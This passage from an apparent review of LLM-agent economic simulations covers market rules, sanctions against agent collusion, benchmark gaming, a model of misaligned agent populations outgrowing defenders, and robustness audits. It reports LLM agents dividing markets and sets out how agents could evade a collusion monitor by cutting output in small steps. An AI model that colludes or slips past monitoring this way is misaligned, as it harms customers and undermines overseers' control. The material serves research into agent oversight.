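- *Bilateral bargaining:* the program pairs buyers and sellers at random. Both sides name one price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

Chupilkin ran ten markets of five rounds for each combination of rule and language model. The table gives the percentage of the possible surplus that the agents achieved:

| Rule | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trades per round |
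|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 2.55 |
| Double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 1.91 |

The best and worst rules differed by 32 percentage points on average, compared with 24 points between the best and worst models, averaged over the five rules. The choice of rule therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

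The effect of the market rule also depends on the model. Gemini agents captured the whole surplus in the call market but only about a third of it in the double auction, while Claude agents did better in the double auction. A company that tested Gemini agents only in a call market would overestimate how well they trade in a double auction. A platform that chose the call market because it had the best average result would have picked a worse rule for Claude agents than the double auction.

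### Where the surplus went

The posted-price rules lost surplus mainly because too few agents traded. With an average of 1.52 trades per round, no choice of traders could yield more than 78% of the surplus. Rounds with no trades were unusual, but when several buyers choose the same low-priced seller, only one of them gets the unit.

In the double auction, the agents averaged 2.42 trades per round, close to the efficient three. If every round had consisted of either the three efficient trades or none, that average would still have given 81% of the surplus. The agents achieved 71.5%, so the wrong agents must sometimes have traded. For example, the buyer with a value of 50 might arrive early and buy from the seller with a cost of 30, which could leave the buyer with a value of 100 only the seller with a cost of 85. All eight agents can still trade at a profit, but their total surplus is 85 instead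 of 120. A call market makes this mistake less likely because it compares all the bids and asks before anyone trades.

Even if every random pair traded whenever the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost, bilateral bargaining would produce an average surplus of 101.25, or 84% of the maximum. Random pairing therefore accounts for about 16 of the 44 percentage points lost, and the other 28 were lost when pairs failed to agree on a profitable trade. Gemini's 81.0% is close to the 84% limit. Bilateral bargaining was the least efficient rule, but its trade prices were the closest to the competitive range, so a ranking by price alone would have put it first.

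The rules also determined who gained. Buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The agents that named the price gave away most of the gain by making their offers attractive enough for the other side to accept. A platform that decides whose agents make the offers may therefore also be deciding how buyers and sellers divide the surplus.

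These percentages come from experiments with one set of values and costs, short prompts, and models from 2025. The program stopped agents from trading at a loss, and it treated any reply it could not interpret as a pass, so formatting errors may look like reluctance to trade. The double auction was stricter than a real exchange, where traders can revise their offers. Chupilkin presents the results as evidence that rules matter, not as fixed properties of the rules or the models.

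### A ban compared with fines

Unlike a trading rule, which determines which actions are possible, competition law mostly leaves firms free to act and punishes violations afterwards. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such punishment works on LLM agents, which can arrive at collusive prices without being told to collude.

The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. Two firms make the same two products, and each can make one of them more cheaply. The design follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which LLM agents often divided the market, with each firm specialising in the product it could make more cheaply.

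In Lin's version, the price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm has a unit cost of 40 for one product and 50 for the other. If each firm chooses its best quantities given what the other produces, both prices are 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm sells only its lower-cost product and leaves the other to its rival, it can charge 70 and earn 1,800.

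Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, firms simply maximised long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The third replaced the ban with a system of sanctions:

1. Before the first round, the program creates a file that lists the possible statuses of a firm, the permitted moves between them, the fines and the ways back to good standing.
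2. In every round, a monitoring program checks quantities and market shares for four signs: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
3. If a measure crosses its threshold, the monitor opens a case. A second program can then move the firm from active to warned, from warned to fined, and finally to suspended.
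4. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, for example five rounds.
5. Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm that stops dividing the market for two rounds earns a credit, which lowers its fine by one level.
6. The firm's next prompt states its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

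According to the paper, such a system deters collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In Lin's market, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 per round. A 35% fine comes to 630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of being fined in a given round is at least 56%. At the top rate of 100%, a 20% chance is enough.

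The researchers ran 90 markets under each regime, with six pairings of GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each market from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how concentrated production was and how much more firms specialised than they would under competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
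| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings. The ban had little effect overall. Pairs of GPT-5 mini agents scored higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93), but the difference could be due to chance, since each regime had 15 markets.

The threat of sanctions alone did not prevent coordination. Across the 90 markets, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine markets had no warning or sanction. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

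The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under sanctions also received updated notices telling them to produce both products, but the ban was a fixed text with no feedback. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

### Could firms learn to evade the monitor?

The monitor punished concentration and specialisation, the same two things the collusion score measures. The experiment therefore shows that agents change behaviour that costs them money, but it gives less direct evidence that customers benefit. The researchers chose the sanction settings by first discarding versions that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs, which reduces the chance that the final figures merely reflect a lucky choice.

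Specialisation does not always harm customers. If the two firms competed on price, the cheaper producer would also take the whole market for its product, at a price just below its rival's cost of 50. The harm comes from producing too little, which the collusion score does not measure because it depends on ratios that stay the same if both firms cut all their production by the same percentage.

Applying the score to Lin's market shows the gap:

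| Behaviour | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Each firm takes one product | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Both firms cut all output by 23% | 71.8 | 1,588 | 0 |

Customers pay the most in the last case, which scores the same as competition. The monitor could detect both firms cutting production at once, but it reacts only to changes above a minimum size, so the firms could avoid detection by cutting in small steps. To detect the result, it would have to compare prices with costs, and a real authority may not know the costs.

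It is unclear whether LLM agents would find this strategy. It is less profitable than dividing the market, and each firm would be tempted to raise its output again. The notices also named the kinds of behaviour under review but not the thresholds, though agents with more experience could learn what triggers a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may invite gaming, and call for tests that search for loopholes. They also suggest training agents to maximise profit after fines. Such training would reward competition, but it would equally reward collusion that the monitor misses. The measured reduction is therefore good evidence about agents meeting this monitor for the first time, but weak evidence about agents trained against it.

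### Three ways to treat a copy

Sanctions have to apply to a particular firm, and the firm's record of warnings and fines stays with it. Because software can be copied, the rules must define whether a copy counts as a new firm. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) compares three answers.

The simulation has 16 providers that plan routes, an exact copy of each provider's planning software, and eight customers. The customers post 64 tasks with payment set aside in advance, and there is enough computing power for four tasks at a time. The same program runs the tasks in every version. Only the rules about the copies change:

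| Status of the copy | Who owns the copied skill | Who must do the task | Who gets paid | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | A temporary worker program | The original provider | 24 |
| Successor | The copy | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the task | 40 |

The totals include the eight customers. Under licensing, there are also 64 worker programs, one per task, which have no accounts and disappear when their task is done. A successor inherits its original's standing commitment to customers, but not its money or later history. When either the original or the successor completes a task they share, the duty ends for both.

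All 64 tasks succeeded in all three versions, with identical routes, checks and completion times, as expected, because the same software did the work. The technical record does not show how many economic participants there are, who owns the skill or who owes the work, because the institution determines those facts.

The difference would matter to a monitor like the one in the Cournot market, which measured concentration by summing the squares of the firms' market shares. If 16 equal providers each add a copy that counts as a new supplier, this index falls from 0.063 to 0.031, although customers have no new kind of planner to choose from. A copy with no history would also start with a clean record, like the replacement accounts that the dishonest seller opened in the simulated used-car market.

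Each arrangement would handle a failed task differently. A customer could make a claim against the copy in the first version and against either member of the pair in the third. Under licensing, the duty falls on a worker program that owns nothing and soon disappears, so a practical version would need to make the original provider liable. The simulation did not test these differences, because no task failed. The rule that successors could not inherit money also had no effect, because the founders started with empty accounts.

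Gurney and Morstatter argue that designers should not assume existing legal forms are the only choices, since those forms developed for people, who cannot copy themselves. They found close parallels to the successor rule in company law and group commitments but no complete match, and they call the rule a candidate for a new kind of institution. They make no claims about efficiency, incentives or realism.

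### Regulators and journalists with their own incentives

In all these experiments, the program enforces the rules automatically and at no cost. Real regulators have budgets and may decide that enforcement isn't worth the expense. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model this choice with four populations:

- *Developers* build either safe AI, at an extra cost c_P, or unsafe AI. They earn b_P when a user adopts their product.
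- *Regulators* either enforce safety rules, at a cost c_R, or do nothing. They earn b_R when a user adopts, for example through taxes. Enforcement imposes a penalty u on an unsafe developer whose product is in use.
- *Commentators*, such as journalists, either pay c_I to investigate, which always leads to a correct recommendation, or guess and are wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation improves their reputation by b_I, and a wrong one damages it by c_w.
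- *Users* either follow the recommendation or never adopt. Safe AI is worth b_U to them, and unsafe AI is worth ε times as much. If ε is negative, unsafe AI harms them.

Within each population, the choice that pays better spreads according to the replicator equation. Suppose all users follow recommendations. An investigating commentator earns b_I − c_I, and one who guesses earns (1 − p_w) × b_I − p_w × c_w on average. Investigating therefore pays if

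p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I

If guesses are wrong half the time and a mistake costs 1, any positive reputational benefit is enough to justify an investigation that costs 0.5. If the investigation costs 5, the benefit has to exceed 9, which is more than twice what the other groups gain from adoption in the paper's numerical examples.

The other conditions depend on whom the commentators investigate. A population in which everyone investigates, follows recommendations and builds safely is stable under these conditions:

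| | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate | p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I | p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I |
| Developers build safely | b_P > c_P | u > c_P |
| Regulators enforce | No; developers are already safe | b_R > c_R |

In the paper's examples, a developer gains 4 (b_P) when users adopt its system, and making the system safe costs 0.5 (c_P). When commentators investigate developers, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing, because users are warned and stay away. Regulators don't need to step in, which saves them the cost of enforcement. If commentators guess instead and are wrong half the time, a safe developer earns only 1.5. Without enforcement, an unsafe one earns 2.0, so unsafe development spreads.

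When commentators investigate regulators, users adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. Regulators then have a reason to enforce them as long as enforcement costs less than they gain from adoption, and developers act safely as long as the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. If the regulator's gain from adoption (b_R) is 4, the arrangement works when the cost of enforcement (c_R) is 0.5 and fails when it is 5.

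Balabanova and colleagues conclude that governments should make developers and regulators more transparent, because this lowers the cost of investigating them. The model's formulas support this, but their conditions only guarantee that good behaviour persists once it is common. If unsafe AI harms users, a population without trust, investigation, enforcement or safe development is also stable. Most of the paper's numerical examples exclude products that harm users, which are the ones that most need regulation. These examples set ε to 0.2, so users gain a little even from unsafe AI and have no reason to refuse it.

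The researchers also had LLM agents, using GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play the four roles. Each prompt listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and the agents chose once, without communicating. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough, and regulators did not enforce when commentators investigated the developers. But regulators also mostly failed to enforce when they were investigated themselves, and developers were less safe than predicted. This was a poor test of a theory about behaviour that spreads over time, because agents that choose only once can't see a strategy fail and change it.

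### An economy built around benchmark scores

Balabanova's commentators either know the truth or guess. In practice, customers and investors often rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate AI companies competing for benchmark scores.

Six fictional companies have different abilities in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and independent action. Every simulated month, each company divides its budget among research, safety and product development. An evaluator then publishes benchmark scores, safety incidents may occur, and the media report on them. Customers decide whether to switch companies, the regulator decides whether to act, and investors decide where to put their money. A run lasts 40 months. Either LLM agents or fixed rules make the decisions for companies, the regulator and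 investors, while customers always follow fixed rules.

Several parameters push companies towards safety. A critical incident lowers customers' satisfaction by 0.20, or by more if the company is large. For comparison, a company's abilities contribute at most 1 to satisfaction. The regulator cannot see a model's true abilities, but it can issue warnings, require disclosure, impose penalties or order an audit. An audit makes the company's research 15% less productive for three months but cannot block a release.

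However, a company that follows the benchmark scores will devote too little of its research to safety by the end of the run. When companies allocate research, they give 80% of the weight to what they believe the benchmarks reward and at most 20% to signals from customers. Safety makes up about 15% of what the full set of 13 benchmarks measures, while its share of customers' needs rises from 16% to 22% over the run.

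Unlike Balabanova's model, this one does not give a formula for when companies behave safely. In the version with fixed rules, a company moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety after a critical incident because Dave and colleagues wrote that rule. LLM agents choose for themselves, and in one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the companies' safety spending ranged from about 10% to 44%. The market leader in that run lost 36 percentage points of market share in the month of a critical incident but ended with about 68% of the market. Because this was a single run, it does not establish how often safety failures are punished this lightly.

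### When secret tests help and when they don't

The main experiment varies whether the evaluator publishes the test questions and the weight given to each ability, or keeps them private. The usual argument for private tests is that companies cannot train for them. Dave and colleagues compare each benchmark score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches most closely. If the score is higher, the benchmark overstates how satisfied those customers are.

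When LLM agents made the decisions, private tests narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. They widened it on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) in all ten matched runs.

The simulation assumes that a private test weights abilities slightly differently from the public version. Suppose a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A model that scores 0.6 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning gets a total of 0.67. If the private version weights the two equally, the total rises to 0.70, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. Companies in the simulation tend to be stronger at reasoning than at knowledge because the other benchmarks reward reasoning, so the private clinical test inflates their scores.

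The pattern disappeared when the private version used the same weights as the public one. In runs with fixed rules, the change in weights directly explained 93% to 96% of the effect, and the change in companies' behaviour explained very little. The simulated competition still mattered, because applying the private weights to the companies' starting abilities predicts the wrong direction for three benchmarks. At that point the companies had not yet specialised in what the tests reward.

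The result depends on choices that Dave and colleagues made by hand, including the weights. When they added a benchmark of specialist knowledge at the start, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in runs with fixed rules. When they considered only customers with a strong need for safety, the effect reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. The model also combines memorised questions, training for the test and differences in test design into a single change of weights, so it cannot show how well secrecy prevents any one of them. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction of any real market.

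The hypothesis is also relevant to Balabanova's proposal that good journalism can replace regulation. Developers in that model benefit from building safe products because an investigation always reveals whether a product is safe. If journalists rely on benchmark scores, developers benefit from whatever raises the score, and cheaper investigations would not make products safer unless the benchmark measured safety well.

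## How far the results depend on modelling assumptions

Dave and colleagues' result on secret tests depended on weights that another modeller could have chosen differently. Results in artificial economies can depend on four things:

- *Parameters* are the numbers in a model, such as the fraction of agents that defenders shut down in each interval.
- *Structure* is the form of the equations and rules, including what they leave out. Farmer's price-impact function and Scholl's market clearing are two structures for the same kind of market.
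- *The agent* is whatever makes the decisions. For an LLM agent, this covers the model, its version, the prompt and the memory.
- *Chance* gives different outcomes from identical settings.

Sensitivity analysis systematically tests how much a model's output changes when its assumptions or parameters change. Its standard methods mainly vary parameters.

### Changing one parameter at a time

One-at-a-time analysis changes a single parameter and keeps the others at their base values. Crawley and Tanaka's formula for the critical population is a convenient example because anyone can recalculate it. A population of misaligned agents tends to grow above this size and shrink below it. In the base case, 16 agents working together succeed 10% of the time, which gives

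N_crit = 16 × [0.90 / (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

Here p_crit is the success rate at which gains balance losses, and the collaboration gain β measures how much adding agents helps.

| Change from the base case | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None (β = 0.035, p_crit = 0.20) | 463 |
| β doubled to 0.07 | 86 |
| β halved to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| p_crit raised to 0.25 | 2,930 |

The threshold moves so far because β is in the exponent. Halving β doubles the exponent from about 29 to 57, so 1.125 raised to that exponent increases from about 29 to about 840. The change in p_crit raises the threshold more than sixfold, though it could mean only that defenders shut down 25% of agents per interval instead of 20%.

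The available data don't narrow down the threshold much. Crawley and Tanaka's fitted values of β for one model on one software-security benchmark give thresholds between about 88 and 1,780.

### Changing several parameters at once

One-at-a-time analysis can miss interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together over their plausible ranges. A small version with two values of each parameter gives these critical populations:

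| | p_crit = 0.20 | p_crit = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.035 | 463 | 2,927 |
| β = 0.07 | 86 | 216 |

Doubling β alone lowers the threshold from 463 by 377, and raising p_crit alone increases it by 2,464. With both changes, the formula gives a threshold of 216, whereas adding the separate effects to 463 would give 2,550.

A widely used global method, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the variance of the output among the parameters. *SSRCA* (2025), a paper on sensitivity analysis for agent-based models, uses its total-effect index:

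total effect = (average variance when only this parameter changes) / (total variance)

If the four combinations in the table are equally likely, the total variance is about 1,357,000. When only β changes, the variance is about 36,000 at a p_crit of 0.20 and 1,837,000 at 0.25, an average of about 936,000. The total effect of β is therefore 0.69, and the same calculation gives 0.56 for p_crit. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction, which accounts for a quarter of the variance. The interaction falls to about 3% if the analyst uses the logarithm of the threshold instead of the threshold itself.

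Global analysis needs many runs. According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a Sobol analysis takes M × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of parameters and M is a sample size in the hundreds or thousands. Five parameters and an M of 1,000 would take 7,000 runs. That is easy for a formula, but a simulation in which 100 LLM agents each act in 30% of 15 rounds needs about 450 model calls per run, or more than three million for all 7,000 runs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) cites a COVID-19 model for which a global analysis of two to four of the 14 parameters took more than 10,000 simulations.

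Researchers can reduce the computation needed by first screening for influential parameters. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the Morris method as a common first step. This method changes one parameter at a time from many different starting points. Researchers can also fit a fast approximation of the model to a limited number of runs and analyse the approximation instead.

Many global sensitivity analysis methods assume that every input can vary independently. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) points out that farming decisions break this assumption, because some operations are optional and depend on others. Simulations of LLM agents have the same problem, since the format of an agent's memory matters only if the agent has a memory.

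Chance can hide the effect of a parameter. Suppose the average outcome has a variance of 4 across parameter settings, while repeated runs at one setting have a variance of 12. With a single run per setting, the parameters account for 4/16, or 25%, of the variance in the results. Averaging 30 runs per setting cuts the variance due to chance to 0.4 and raises the parameters' share to 91%.

### Changing the structure

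Varying the parameters tests a model only within its existing equations. Crawley and Tanaka's main model assumes that the useful work a group does rises in proportion to its size. In an appendix, they replace this assumption and keep the other base values:

| How work grows with the number of agents | Populations that tend to grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion | Above 463 |
| More slowly (as the number of agents to the power 0.72) | Above 1,714 |
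| Levels off over a scale of 1,500 agents | Above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | 761 to 2,610 |

Slower growth in work has the same effect as a lower β, so estimating β directly from success rates already accounts for it. If work levels off, however, no population, whatever its size, grows when β is below about 0.026. The lowest fitted value for the software-security benchmark, 0.025, is just under that limit. If work peaks and then falls, very large groups shrink because coordination costs outweigh the extra work. Crawley and Tanaka note that these groups shrink only if the agents cannot avoid the congestion, for example by splitting into independent groups.

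They also suggest that defenders might detect large populations more easily, but don't work out the consequences. Suppose the fraction of agents lost per interval starts at 20% and rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 agents. If a joint success doubles the population (κ = 1), the expected change per interval is

N × [p(N) − 0.20 − N/100,000]

| Agents | Chance of joint success | Fraction lost | Expected change |
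|---|---|---|---|
| 463 | 20.0% | 20.5% | −0.5% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 21.0% | +1.1% |
| 5,000 | 26.4% | 25.0% | +1.4% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% |

The threshold rises from 463 to about 570, and growth stops at about 7,400 agents. Populations above that limit tend to shrink back towards it. If losses rose by more than about 2.2 percentage points per 1,000 agents, no population would tend to grow at all. Varying β and p_crit in the original formula could not have revealed an upper limit, because nothing in the formula could produce one. To determine whether to expect unlimited growth, a limited outbreak or no growth, a laboratory would have to measure how both detection and collaboration change with population size.

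### One persona in three formats

In simulations with LLM agents, even the layout of a prompt is a modelling assumption. Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that researchers should test such choices before drawing conclusions. The same group published more detailed measurements in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026).

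In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the other's behaviour. Ye and colleagues wrote this description as prose, a list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the prose, 23% with the list and 97% with the table.

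The prose version ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table make "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate item. This slight difference in wording may have encouraged defection, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 agents with the table cooperated almost as much as those with the prose.

Describing the game in moral terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player, raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19.3 percentage points but had no clear effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The format of the agents' memories mattered less. It changed cooperation by up to 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 and up to 13.8 points for Gemini, but Gemini's results varied so much between runs that its change could be due to chance.

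### When interaction amplifies a small change

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one copies its opponent's last move. The table compares the average effect of a new persona format against these programs with its effect between two LLM agents. All figures are changes in cooperation in percentage points, regardless of direction:

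| Model | List instead of prose, against programs | List instead of prose, between LLM agents | Table instead of prose, against programs | Table instead of prose, between LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction between LLM agents increased the effect of the list for three models and reduced it for DeepSeek. It increased the effect of the table for Gemini but reduced it for GPT-5.2 and Claude. The list made cooperation between two agents collapse, but someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against simple programs would have worried about the table instead.

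Retaliation is a likely reason for the amplification. If one agent defects a little more often, the other may defect in return, so a small difference can affect most of the ten rounds.

Reactions to the other player's moves cannot explain everything, though. In the May paper, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the prose when they played the program that always cooperates. That is the largest possible gap, so the agents with the table must have defected from the first round. When two agents with the table played each other, they cooperated 97% of the time, so they must usually have cooperated in the first round. No agent had seen the other player move before that round, so something else in the set-up must have differed, most likely the prompt. In the memory tests, for example, the other player is labelled "Opponent" in the history shown to a single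 agent but "Other agent" in the version for two LLM agents. Part of the effect that Ye and colleagues attribute to interaction may therefore be another effect of wording.

### Personas on a social network

In the group's other experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured what share of the agents' replies and reposts went to agents with the same opinion. Writing the personas as prose instead of a list lowered this share with some models and raised it with others. The share fell by 5.1 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and 2.3 points with Gemini, but rose by 1.0 points with Claude and 7.2 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

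The change would have been easy to miss with GPT-5.2 because its agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or staying silent, in 99.7% of matched decisions. They picked the same person to respond to in only 55.1%, but this figure understates the agreement because it counts decisions with no target in either version as disagreements.

The starting network also affected the results. Ye and colleagues reported in May that, with GPT-5.2, 46.2% of interactions were between agents with the same opinion when the starting network had few links between like-minded agents. With moderately more such links, the share was 54.2%, so most interactions were between agents who agreed.

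The two papers report different effects for other settings with GPT-5.2. Both measure separation by opinion on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random mixing and 1 is complete separation. In the May paper, showing each agent up to ten posts instead of five increased separation by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no clear effect. In the October paper, the extra posts changed separation by only 0.001, while more activity increased it by 0.068. The October paper's 95% confidence interval for the effect of extra posts runs from −0.018 to 0.021, which excludes the May estimate. The October paper compared matched pairs of runs, which can reveal a previously hidden effect, but this does not explain why the effect of extra posts vanished. The discrepancy suggests that robustness tests also need to be repeated.

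### Matching the test to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose a five-step audit. Researchers state their claim, list the choices it might depend on, decide in advance what to vary and which result must still hold, report what changed, and limit the claim to the conditions they tested. The verdict can be robust, limited in scope, dependent on implementation or inconclusive.

To decide between the middle two verdicts, researchers ask whether the modelling choice they varied has a counterpart in what they are studying. People have links to like-minded people, so if separation appears only when such links are common, the claim holds for networks with many such links. Nothing in a human population corresponds to writing a persona as a list, so a result that depends on that format is weak evidence about people.

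Stronger claims need more testing. For an exploratory idea, Ye and colleagues ask researchers to check that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Causal claims also require tests of alternative designs. Policy advice requires the most testing, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

Ye and colleagues accept some researchers' objection that every empirical method is sensitive to something, but reply that other fields have standard procedures for dealing with it. They say that researchers who find a full audit too expensive can test the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left out. Even a fairly thorough audit is affordable in a small game. Ye and colleagues varied the persona, the description of the game and the memory one at a time, so they could not measure interactions between them. Testing all 36 combinations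 30 times on each of four models would take 4,320 games and about 86,000 model calls.

### Findings that change with one assumption

Several of the simulations in earlier sections already contain a test of this kind, or another study supplies one:

| Study | Finding | Assumption changed | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka | Populations above 463 agents keep growing | Losses rise with population, as in the example above | Growth stops at about 7,400 |
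| Farmer | Relationships between trading strategies stay roughly constant | Market clearing sets prices (Scholl and colleagues) | Relationships change with the division of wealth |
| Johnson | Groups reduce overload among 15 agents | Capacity of 10 instead of 6 | Groups increase overload |
| Hansen and colleagues | Larger models run out of energy | No charge for model size | No model runs out |
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning sellers keep prices high | Sellers trained separately (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | Profits fall to about the competitive level |
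| Chupilkin | Gemini agents capture the whole surplus | Double auction instead of call market | They capture 35% |
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning investors leave a sound fund that sometimes defaults | LLM investors who know the odds | They stay |
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.2 agents cooperate 98% of the time | Persona written as a list | They cooperate 23% of the time |

A result that changes with the modelling assumptions can still be useful. Capacity and trading rules differ between real systems, so operators can use Johnson's and Chupilkin's results to see where each finding applies. The researchers invented the charge for model size, so a finding that depends on it needs evidence that real agents face a similar charge.

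A finding can also hold when a model's settings vary but fail when its structure changes. Calvano's result held across a large grid of learning settings, but the grid did not include the structural change of facing unfamiliar rivals.

### The dispute over simulated people

A simulated result can stay the same under every change of prompt and parameter and still be wrong about people. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act like an "average persona", giving typical responses with too little variety. In one game, players guess a number and try to come closest to two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people, such as 33 and 50, but chose less common numbers much less often than people did. Such a model could predict the most popular guess correctly and still get prices wrong in a market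 where unusual participants move them.

Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies. Seven did not compare their results with human data. The other 14 all compared averages, but only nine of them checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less.

Other critics focus on opacity. Larooij and Törnberg, whom Wu and colleagues cite, argue that genuine social phenomena are hard to distinguish from artefacts of a language model's training data. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that believable dialogue doesn't show that an agent makes decisions as a person would. They add that a rigorous simulated environment can make agents seem credible even though nobody has validated their behaviour.

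Anthis and colleagues defend LLM simulations as a promising research method if researchers can manage problems such as bias and lack of diversity. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory use if the pattern appears with different random seeds, survives rephrased prompts, holds across models and supports a claim that evidence could refute. The high cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents would probably not survive rephrased prompts. Both sides accept simulations as a source of hypotheses. Taillandier and colleagues reject their use for precise forecasts. They would allow language models in research into causes only as limited parts of a model with explicit rules.

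### When the agents are the systems of interest

Much of this criticism doesn't apply when the simulated agents represent AI agents rather than people. A firm that wants to know how its purchasing agents will behave doesn't need them to be as varied as people. If they all behave alike, that uniformity is a real feature of the deployed population, and possibly a danger, as in a monoculture.

Dependence on prompt format should also be interpreted differently in a study of AI agents, because the format is a real condition that limits the scope of a finding. A company may actually write its agents' instructions as a list, and the experiments with GPT-5.2 suggest that this could determine whether two agents cooperate, so it is useful to know when a result depends on the format.

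Wu and colleagues criticise Lopez-Lira for calling his simulated stock market realistic without comparing it with real data. His finding that LLM traders follow instructions even at a loss doesn't depend on a comparison with human traders, but the claim of realism does, because actual markets also contain people and other software.

Opacity is still a problem, even though a purchasing agent doesn't need to think like a person. If researchers don't know why it acts as it does, they can't tell which untested situations would change its behaviour. They also still need to validate the simulations, but against records of deployed agents rather than human experiments.

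The difference between experimental prompts and real deployments may affect the results most. An agent in a pricing experiment typically receives clear rules, a few permitted actions and an exact report of its profit. A deployed agent may take instructions from its developer and several users, work with unreliable tools and answer to a person who can overrule it. Any of these differences could affect behaviour more than how a persona is laid out in the prompt, but few experiments vary them. A firm can make its tests more like real use by running its complete software on realistic tasks.

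LLM agents may also recognise that they are in an experiment. Wu and colleagues note that language models can infer a scenario even after researchers remove identifying details, and some of the simulated investors in Anand's study recognised a standard problem from game theory. Goldstein argues that AI agents cannot tell an experiment from a real market, but this is more convincing for Q-learning agents, which receive only numbers, than for language models.

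### When the model is replaced

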